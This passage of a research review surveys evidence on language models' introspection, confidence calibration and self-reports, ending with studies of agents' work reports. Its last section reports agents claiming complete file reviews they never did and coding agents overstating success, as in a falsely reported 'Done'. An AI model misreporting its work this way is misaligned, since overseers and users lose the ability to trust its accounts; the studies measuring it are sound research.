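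Lindsey reserves the word "introspection" for access to internal states and prefers "self-modelling" for reports of the form "in situation X, I would do Y". By this distinction, a model's estimate of how often it hedges is self-modelling, as are the self-predictions in Binder and colleagues' experiments. A model could detect every injected concept and still be unable to estimate how often it hedges.

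### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injected pattern in 53.9% of its usable responses, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the model could read the content of the injected pattern, its wrong guesses should at least have been related to it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that also process images, similarly concludes that frequent detection does not imply reliable identification.

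Lederman and Mahowald also found that some apparent detections are not genuine. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where Qwen answered "yes" clearly more often about itself, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It claimed injections more often than this, so there is a real effect, but the measured size of that effect depends heavily on which control a researcher subtracts.

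Training also affects the answers. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma3-27B before assistant training reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another open model, the ability to tell the two cases apart first appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. But assistant training also seems to suppress correct reports. When the researchers removed the internal direction linked to refusals from the trained Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. A model may therefore answer "no" even when it has internal information it could use to detect the injection.

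### The objection from unusual inputs

Singh and colleagues replied in May 2026 that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense. For that, they argue, a report must require privileged access and must come from second-order computation, their term for a model representing its own states as states. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside it gets too large. Its reports could be very accurate, but there would be no reason to think the program monitors its states as such.

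Some earlier evidence does not meet the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Success seemed to show that the model had access to its activations. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, which are the numbers a model looks up for each word before further processing. This classifier matched or outperformed the model. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary internal direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

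They found the same thing when they tested whether models know how strongly they hold a belief. The models had to say how far their internal states favoured a remembered fact ("Paris") over a false claim in the prompt ("Rome"), choosing from three levels. They were right 42 to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only the embeddings of two names were right 48 to 57% of the time.

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added "gaslight" trials, in which they insisted in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection on these trials too.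 Gemma-3-27B did so on 48.5% of them, compared with 10.9% of the trials with a real injection.

Those models could report only an injection or no injection, so they may have chosen "injection" as the closest available answer to a very strange prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance with their main wording. With a more conversational wording, it answered as follows.

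| What the researchers did | "Nothing" (%) | "Injection" (%) | "Prompt manipulation" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Added a misleading prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. But the answers contain some information, since about 58% of Llama's "injection" answers would be right if all three kinds of trial were equally common, compared with 33% by chance. That estimate is generous because the researchers report the layer and strength that gave the best detection. They also accept that a model could monitor its states without knowing where a disturbance came from, so even a perfect score would not have met their second condition.

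### Finding where the change is

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a test to address these objections. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept into its internal states at one of them or at none. The text is always the same, so the model can't work out the position by reading it, and a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help it pick the right word. Three small models found the right position in 44 to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had first selected the concepts that each model located best, so the rate for a typical concept would be lower.

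They also traced part of the mechanism. One group of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, affects whether the model reports a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers pointed these later heads at a different word, that word became the most frequent answer. This is strong evidence that the report depends on an internal signal. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection, as long as the report isn't just a direct translation of the disturbance into words. They disagree with Singh and colleagues partly about how to define introspection.

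However, the signal may be very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to locate the change from the activations at the end of the prompt. Even in an OLMo 3 model with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. Early in training, the classifier's accuracy reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of this training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the injection was at layer 6 instead of layer 0. A model can carry information about itself long before its reports use it, and reporting such an obvious trace doesn't show that it can report subtler ones.

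Only a fairly narrow part of Lindsey's original claim still holds up. Some models' answers depend on changes to their activations that the text doesn't reveal, and nobody has found another explanation for this. The evidence doesn't show that these models can reliably tell what changed, or distinguish an injected change from a strange prompt. Lindsey describes models' ability to detect such changes as highly unreliable and suggests that several narrow mechanisms may be responsible.

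It is also unclear how closely injected patterns resemble the states that arise in ordinary use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect anomalies also help produce reports of signals that arise within the model itself. This is some reason to think the injection results carry over to ordinary use, but the study trained its models to give such reports. By contrast, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models don't report injected pain states.

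### Reporting the temperature setting

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. An earlier paper on introspection described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues, in their paper on privileged self-access, tested whether making this judgement requires any access to the model itself.

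Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. In a second study, models judged the temperature either just after writing a sentence or when given a finished sentence by themselves or another model. They were no more accurate just after writing than when judging another model's sentence, and neither kind of judgement beat chance.

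This shows how a model can appear to report an internal setting when it is only judging the style of its text. It is less informative about states inside the network. Software normally applies the temperature after the network has scored the possible next words, so the setting affects the activations only through the words already chosen, and a model would have had little to introspect on.

### Changing an internal state from feedback

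Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control a hidden state, which is a different ability from reporting one. They borrowed the method from neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score after each repetition. The score came from a classifier that measured a property of the model's activations, such as how positive they were, but the model never learned which property. An observer with only the transcript couldn't work it out either.

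The researchers rewarded one direction in some sessions and the opposite direction in others, then compared the results at the final turn. Across 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, far more than chance would produce. But every effect was small (below 0.5 on standardised scales), and more than half of the significant results came from one of the three datasets. In the sessions they plot for the middle layer, the classifier's reading drifted upwards even when the score was random.

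Lindsey found that models represent aquariums more strongly when told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. In that experiment the prompt names the target, so a model can use its ordinary ability to follow instructions. In the neurofeedback task, the model has to work out the target from its scores. It might fail because it can't read its own state or because it can't learn the target from 50 scores, so the weak results don't rule out access to internal states.

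### Why a rate may be harder to report than a response

Even reliable access to current activations might not help a model report its habits if, as Blandfort and Pawar suggest, no single forward pass contains a rate. Their hypothesis is untested, but a formula makes the reasoning clearer. Let p(x) be the probability that a model hedges when it receives prompt x. Its hedging rate on n legal questions is then the average:

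rate = (1/n) · [p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)]

When a model starts to answer a question, its computation may already contain something close to p(x), the probability that it will hedge on that question, because this probability determines whether it hedges. Training can teach the model to report it. But answering a question never requires the model's average rate of hedging across questions, so there is no reason for a single forward pass to contain that average. On this view, fine-tuning can teach a model to state its average rate only as a stored fact.

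The hypothesis would explain why training on single responses made Blandfort and Pawar's models better at predicting those responses but hardly better at reporting rates. It is less convincing for tendencies that affect every response, such as the planted weights in Plunkett and colleagues' study. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* found that layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and reporting in the models that reported such weights accurately. In the inaccurate models, layer 38 still mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. If a model's hedging came from a similarly constant push towards caution, one forward pass might contain much of the information the model needs to estimate how often it hedges.

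Researchers could separate these cases by training two copies of a model to hedge on legal questions at the same overall rate. The first would have a 40% chance of hedging on each question. The second would always hedge on the 40% of questions that share some incidental feature of wording, and never on the rest. If Blandfort and Pawar are right, the first copy should report its rate more accurately.

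Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by training a classifier to predict a model's rates from its activations. The classifier would have to outperform one given only the input, since the topic of a question is already a good predictor of how much assistants hedge on it. Rubin and colleagues' results also show that a classifier can find information that a model doesn't use in its answers. Researchers would therefore need to alter the internal quantity they found and check whether the model's measured and reported rates change together while its answers about AI assistants in general stay the same.

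## Stated confidence and actual error rates

If a model gives 100 answers and rates each one 80% likely to be right, it has predicted that about 20 are wrong. Stated confidence is therefore a self-report about errors, and researchers can check it by marking the answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that models can state well-calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately.

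An overseer needs calibration to estimate how many errors to expect and discrimination to choose which answers to check. Confidence can even mislead the overseer about which answers to check, as it did when Llama predicted its own refusals.

The accuracy of a model's stated confidence also depends on when the model is asked. Before an attempt, it can judge only from the task, but a good forecast at that point can prevent a serious failure. During a long task it can also use its work so far, and afterwards it can reread its whole answer. In several experiments, confidence became less accurate as this evidence built up, although more evidence should make it more accurate.

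### Forecasts before and during coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched off written reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast.

Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were still better than chance at giving higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the two kinds of task better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models were worse at distinguishing the tasks than several of the Llama and GPT models.

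In a second experiment, each model saw nine coding contracts in turn, stated its chance of success on each, and accepted or declined it. The model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and its code worked, and lost $1 if the code didn't work. Its earlier decisions and results stayed in the conversation. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 such sequences, choosing the contracts so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to complete each one. By the ninth contract, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, although it had failed about half the time.

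Some models nevertheless learned to make money. Let H be the share of the contracts it could complete that a model accepts, and F the share of those it could not complete that it accepts. Then:

Expected profit per contract offered = ½H − ½F

A model that accepts or declines every contract earns nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose even though it had not become better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Its forecasts already separated the two to some degree, so declining more contracts let it avoid some of the bad ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

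Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, so the poor decisions came from forecasts that were too high. They take this to suggest that stated confidence reflects the expectations a model acts on. But each model gave its forecast and made its decision in the same conversation, so it may have partly adjusted one to match the other.

The third experiment used about 500 longer software tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. Ten models had up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of eventually succeeding after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

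The Sonnet models' ability to distinguish tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail improved at first, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, but later it also rose on tasks they went on to fail. An early rise in confidence was therefore more informative than a late one. Several Sonnet models discriminated much better after submitting an answer and reflecting on it. Models that reasoned in writing did no better than the others, which Barkan and colleagues had not expected.

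### Eighty-seven open conjectures

The newest models in those experiments were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied a much more capable model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on research mathematics. They asked the model for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. It gave each conjecture a probability, and copies of the model then worked on all of them for about three weeks.

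An audit removed 13 of the 100 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three did not state a clear true-or-false claim, and two were missing conditions, so the model's correct answers to them did not settle the intended problems. For the remaining 87, the model forecast an average 61.7% chance of solving each problem, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%).

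| Forecast (%) | Conjectures | Average forecast (%) | Solved | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 42 | 52.5 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 60–69 | 19 | 62.1 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 70–79 | 17 | 72.4 | 3 | 17.6 |
| 80–89 | 8 | 82.5 | 3 | 37.5 |
| 90–99 | 1 | 90.0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. But their AUROC was 0.714, so they still ranked the conjectures better than chance.

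Both results can hold because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Suppose someone subtracts the average overshoot, d = 0.513, from every forecast. The order stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but the Brier score improves a great deal:

New Brier score = old Brier score − d² = 0.351 − 0.264 = 0.087

About three quarters of the original score therefore came from an overshoot common to all the forecasts. A real user could not correct for this overshoot so precisely, because the correction uses the results that the forecasts were meant to predict. They would have to estimate the overshoot from earlier problems.

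Even the corrected forecasts are only slightly better than giving every conjecture a 10.3% chance, which would score 0.093. Their ranking is more useful for deciding which conjectures to work on. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). Choosing 17 at random would yield about two solutions.

The ranking result is uncertain because there were only nine solutions. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC. This interval is too narrow because the approximation treats the solutions as independent, although one argument solved two linked conjectures and another solved three.

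The way the model chose the problems may also explain part of the overshoot. If its estimates were noisy but right on average, then by keeping only the conjectures it rated at 50% or more, it would keep many it had overrated and drop many it had underrated. It would then appear overconfident about the ones on the list. Khaitan and colleagues have no forecasts below 50% with which to measure this effect.

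### How close recent models come to calibration

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best recent models are much better calibrated on short questions. The benchmark has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. They are of four kinds: physical puzzles, exact calculations, words at a given place in a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give an average Brier score of 0.1875.

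The researchers tested 15 models three times each. They also tested one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6 | 0.117 | 0.067 |
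| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8 | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. Within each generation, larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were better calibrated, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The human volunteer had the lowest calibration error but answered fewer questions correctly than the best models.

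Calibration is harder when a model has to find the evidence itself. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented finance and insurance documents, with three runs per question. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. The table shows by how many percentage points the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy.

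| Model | Answers with confidence of 90–100, relevant documents only | Answers with confidence of 90–100, full folder | All answers with a stated confidence, full folder (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | +5 | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 | +2 | +1 | +8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | −1 | +1 | +11 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | +16 | +17 | +19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +15 | +19 | +21 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | +12 | +19 | +21 |

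Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max were close to calibrated at their highest confidence levels but overconfident just below them. With the full folder, they were right on only 58 to 65% of the answers they rated 80 to 89 for confidence. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it rated all 123 of its answers 90 or higher, so knowing that an answer was in that range would do little to help a reviewer find the 21 wrong ones.

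These gaps are partly due to marking errors. Sánchez later found that his grading program had marked some right answers wrong, for example when a model wrote a date in another format. Accepting such variants would turn 46 of about 1,470 answers from wrong to right, raising accuracy by about 3 points on average, which is probably not enough to close the larger gaps. A more thorough provisional re-marking changed the results more, lowering the share of wrong answers that had a stated confidence of 80 or more from 72% to about 50%. The sample is also small, so the differences between the three best-calibrated models mean little.

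How overconfident a model appears also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions but underconfident on easy science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which arises whenever confidence falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

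Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and to estimate the chance that the guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. This let them vary the difficulty precisely and compare the estimates with the true chance from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models estimated a 34.2% chance on average, but the true figure was 9.6%.

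Across all these questions, reasoning models were nearly calibrated, with average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%. The other models had average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%. Barkan and colleagues found no such benefit from reasoning on software tasks. This may be because a model can estimate the odds on a lifespan from what it knows about human mortality, while the odds that its own code will work depend on its own mistakes.

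### Estimating the score on a finished test

When a model estimates its score on a test it has just taken, it is reporting its success rate, and its answers are still in the conversation. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, studied such estimates with a drawing game in which players guessed what quick sketches showed. After five practice sketches, players predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. After those 20, they estimated how many they had got right, without having received any marks.

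| Player | Correct out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |

Gemini recognised less than one sketch in 20 on average, yet it was more confident after playing the game than before. ChatGPT did as well as people and, on average, predicted its score about as accurately as people predicted theirs. After the game, ChatGPT overestimated its score by more than three sketches, while people's estimates became more accurate.

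ChatGPT's confidence in single guesses distinguished good guesses from bad ones almost as well as people's did (AUROC 0.76, compared with 0.79), but it failed to give a sensible estimate of how many it had got right in total. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar gap between single responses and rates, but their model had no record of the behaviour it was asked about.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how hard a task feels while they do it, and that models have no such experience. Models judged their accuracy better when the uncertainty was about events in the world. Before the 2024 Oscars, Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted the winners in nine categories 15 times. On average, it estimated that 6.13 of its nine picks would be right, which matched the actual average.

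These models date from 2023 and 2024. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that the project ran for two years and found overconfidence in successive versions of the chatbots. The Sonnet models that became more confident during software tasks were newer, so the problem continued after the models in the drawing game.

### What stated confidence reflects

Much of the models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones in these studies may come from recognising hard questions. In the drawing game, ChatGPT and people tended to be right about the same words (a correlation of 0.87) and confident about the same words (0.88). Someone who knew nothing about ChatGPT could therefore have guessed fairly well which sketches it would get wrong.

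Sánchez also found that the six models in his audit tended to fail on the same questions, although the strength of this pattern depended on how answers were marked. An AUROC above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. Researchers could test for self-knowledge by having a second model forecast the first model's successes, as in the cross-prediction experiments by Binder and colleagues. The experiments on code and conjectures compare each model's forecasts only with its own results.

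Stated confidence can also leave out information that a model has about its errors. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares the confidence that several older models stated with the probability they assigned to their chosen answer when generating it. The models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, nearly always in multiples of five. The probabilities they assigned were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for right answers than for wrong ones.

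Stated confidence is a limited guide to which answers are wrong, partly because the numbers models give are coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites an experiment in which three round numbers made up more than 78% of models' confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. If two answers both get 95, a reader can't tell from the ratings which is more likely to be wrong.

The prompt can also change the confidence a model states. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that three models changed their stated confidence in line with stereotypes when told to answer as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a certain age, race or gender, while their accuracy stayed the same. At least part of their stated confidence therefore came from the assigned persona.

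### Ratings of effort and ability

Models may give more useful self-reports when asked about something other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models work on 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, effort and ability. The researchers treated a high effort rating as a sign of likely failure.

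Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On standard tasks, the best scale for each model had an AUROC about 10 points higher than confidence for proprietary models and 8 points higher for open ones. On hard tasks, the differences were about 7 and 9 points, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage over confidence, because picking the best of several scales after seeing the results favours scales that did well by chance.

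On tasks that mostly require recalling a fact, confidence and ability were still more often the best predictors. This makes sense because a model can fail to recall a fact without any effort. For the GPT model, asking for four possible answers with a confidence for each raised the AUROC of confidence to 0.89, the same as that of its simple ability rating. For two open models, effort was still a much better predictor than any version of the confidence question.

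Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that effort ratings were better calibrated than confidence. This result calls for some caution because effort ratings are not probabilities, so the researchers had to rescale them before comparing them with accuracy.

The same ratings were useful before a model attempted a task. On hard tasks, models could decline to answer after reflecting on one of the scales, or on confidence, effort and ability together. The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer.

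| Model | Must answer everything (%) | After reflecting on confidence (%) | On effort (%) | On ability (%) | On all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
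| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 27.7 | 29.3 |

Claude and DeepSeek gained the most from reflecting on more than their confidence. Their accuracy was highest when they reflected on all three, but both did best with effort alone on a score that also penalises declining questions the model would have got right. Gemini, Qwen and Llama hardly improved under any condition. Their ratings helped predict which questions they would get wrong, but they rarely used this information.

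Some evidence suggests that effort ratings reflect the particular model and not just the task. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for an outside rating of task difficulty. Comparing a model's effort ratings with another model's ratings of the same questions would be a stronger test.

### Whether hedging words follow uncertainty

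Most users never ask a chatbot for a numerical confidence rating and instead judge how sure it is from its wording. But UC Irvine (2025) noted that chatbots did not by default use wording that indicated their confidence. Users may then rely on cues unrelated to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations raise their trust whether or not the answer is right.

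A hedge is useful only if the model and the reader understand it the same way. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

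The models gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People also disagree about this word, with some putting it near zero and others near 50.

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model used the words consistently by giving it a number, asking for a matching word, and later asking what number that word meant. Most models gave a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. An earlier experiment by Belem and colleagues found that when a speaker in a text called something "likely", models interpreted the word as a higher probability if they themselves treated the statement as true. This effect was much larger in models than in people.

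Most models therefore interpret hedging words roughly correctly, but this does not establish whether they hedge on the answers they are most likely to get wrong, or how much they hedge overall. A model's use of "probably" on 40% of its answers helps readers decide which answers to doubt if those answers are right 60% of the time and the others 95% of the time, but not if both groups are right equally often.

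The evidence about numerical confidence suggests that models' wording probably matches their uncertainty only loosely. In a review of this research, Steyvers and Peters found that the confidence models express is less reliable and more inflated than the confidence researchers can derive from their answer probabilities. A model that states 95% for right and wrong answers alike has little basis for choosing "probably" in one place and "certainly" in another, unless its wording draws on information not reflected in its numbers. Models do seem to have some of that information, since Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which prompting models to reflect on their own thinking brought their expressed uncertainty closer to their actual uncertainty.

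## Reports on work the model has just done

It should be easier for a model to report on work it has just finished than to answer most other questions about itself. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, such as commands that open files or run tests. Each command and its result normally stay in the model's context, so the model only has to describe what is already there. By contrast, the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study had to extrapolate to new conditions even when they were given their own measured rates.

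Missing memory alone therefore can't explain most false reports, though it can contribute to them. The earliest steps of a very long task may drop out of the model's context, and an agent that hands part of the job to other agents may see only their summaries. A model can also misjudge work that is still in its context, as the Claude Sonnet models did when they grew more confident during software tasks they eventually failed.

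### Claims about unopened files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents accurately report which files they have read. They gave twelve models five review tasks of 100 to 519 files each. One task was to vet 240 mathematical proofs, and another was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The prompts asked agents to state the scope of their review and put no pressure on them to hide anything. All the files for any one task fitted into the context window of every proprietary model.

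The researchers detected unread files in four steps.

1. They listed every line of text that appeared in only one of the task's files.
2. After each run, they searched the results of the agent's commands for those lines, including commands by any helper agents.
3. If at least one such line from a file had appeared, they counted the file as opened. Seeing a file's name was not enough.
4. For runs with unopened files, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's report and decided whether it admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed a complete review.

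This method is lenient because it counts a whole file as read once the agent has seen one line of it. Even so, agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The last three columns of the table break down those incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs with an unopened file (%) | Admitted the gap (%) | Left the gap out (%) | Claimed a complete review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0 | 0 | 59.0 |
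| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 24.5 | 1.9 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 64.0 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4 | 65.9 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks only) | 100 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 9.8 | 56.1 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 5.1 | 37.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3.8 | 39.7 | 56.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35.0 | 13.3 | 51.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 73.7 |
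| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 14.9 | 22.4 | 62.7 |
| All | 67.9 | 19.6 | 27.5 | 52.8 |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it leaves out the gap or claims the review was complete. The share of these reports that were misleading ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When the researchers had the judge assess each report eight more times, a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

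In one extreme case, Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them. In another run, Opus 5 reported such a gap accurately, giving the number of proofs it had read line by line and naming the largest group it had skipped.

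Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have reviewed all of it about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The claim was therefore weak evidence that an agent had done the work. At most 47% of the 775 claims were true, because only 366 agents had opened all the files.

The tasks also contained planted defects, such as a disabled fraud alarm. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, mostly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap warned their users but missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were hard to find.

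In a second experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of helper agents to share the reading. Requiring helpers reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Overall, misleading reports fell from 46% of runs to just over 30%. A main agent may not know which files its helpers skipped, so missing information could explain some of the misleading reports when helpers were required.

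These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. That is compatible with these results, since Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports among the twelve models but still gave misleading reports on most of the reviews it left incomplete.

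### Reports in everyday coding

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or don't support it, so an unfaithful claim isn't always false. They first collected cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories with eleven subtypes, and some claims belong to several categories.

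| Category | Share of claims (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3 | The agent reports that all changes are in place, but some of the page's controls still work the old way |
| Misreported observations | 13.3 | The agent reports 14 open to-do items when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4 | The agent presents a guess about why an audio player is silent as the established cause |
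| Misattributed evidence | 8.3 | The agent credits a new version of a service with a health check that an older version passed |

In one case of overstated success, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a shared project) that came from a contributor's own copy of the project.

1. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, which all passed.
2. It uploaded the result and reported "Done."
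3. The user looked at the pull request, saw that it still showed conflicts, and questioned the report.
4. The agent checked where the pull request took its changes from and uploaded the work again under the expected name. The pull request did not change.
5. It then found that it had been uploading to the main project instead of the contributor's copy.
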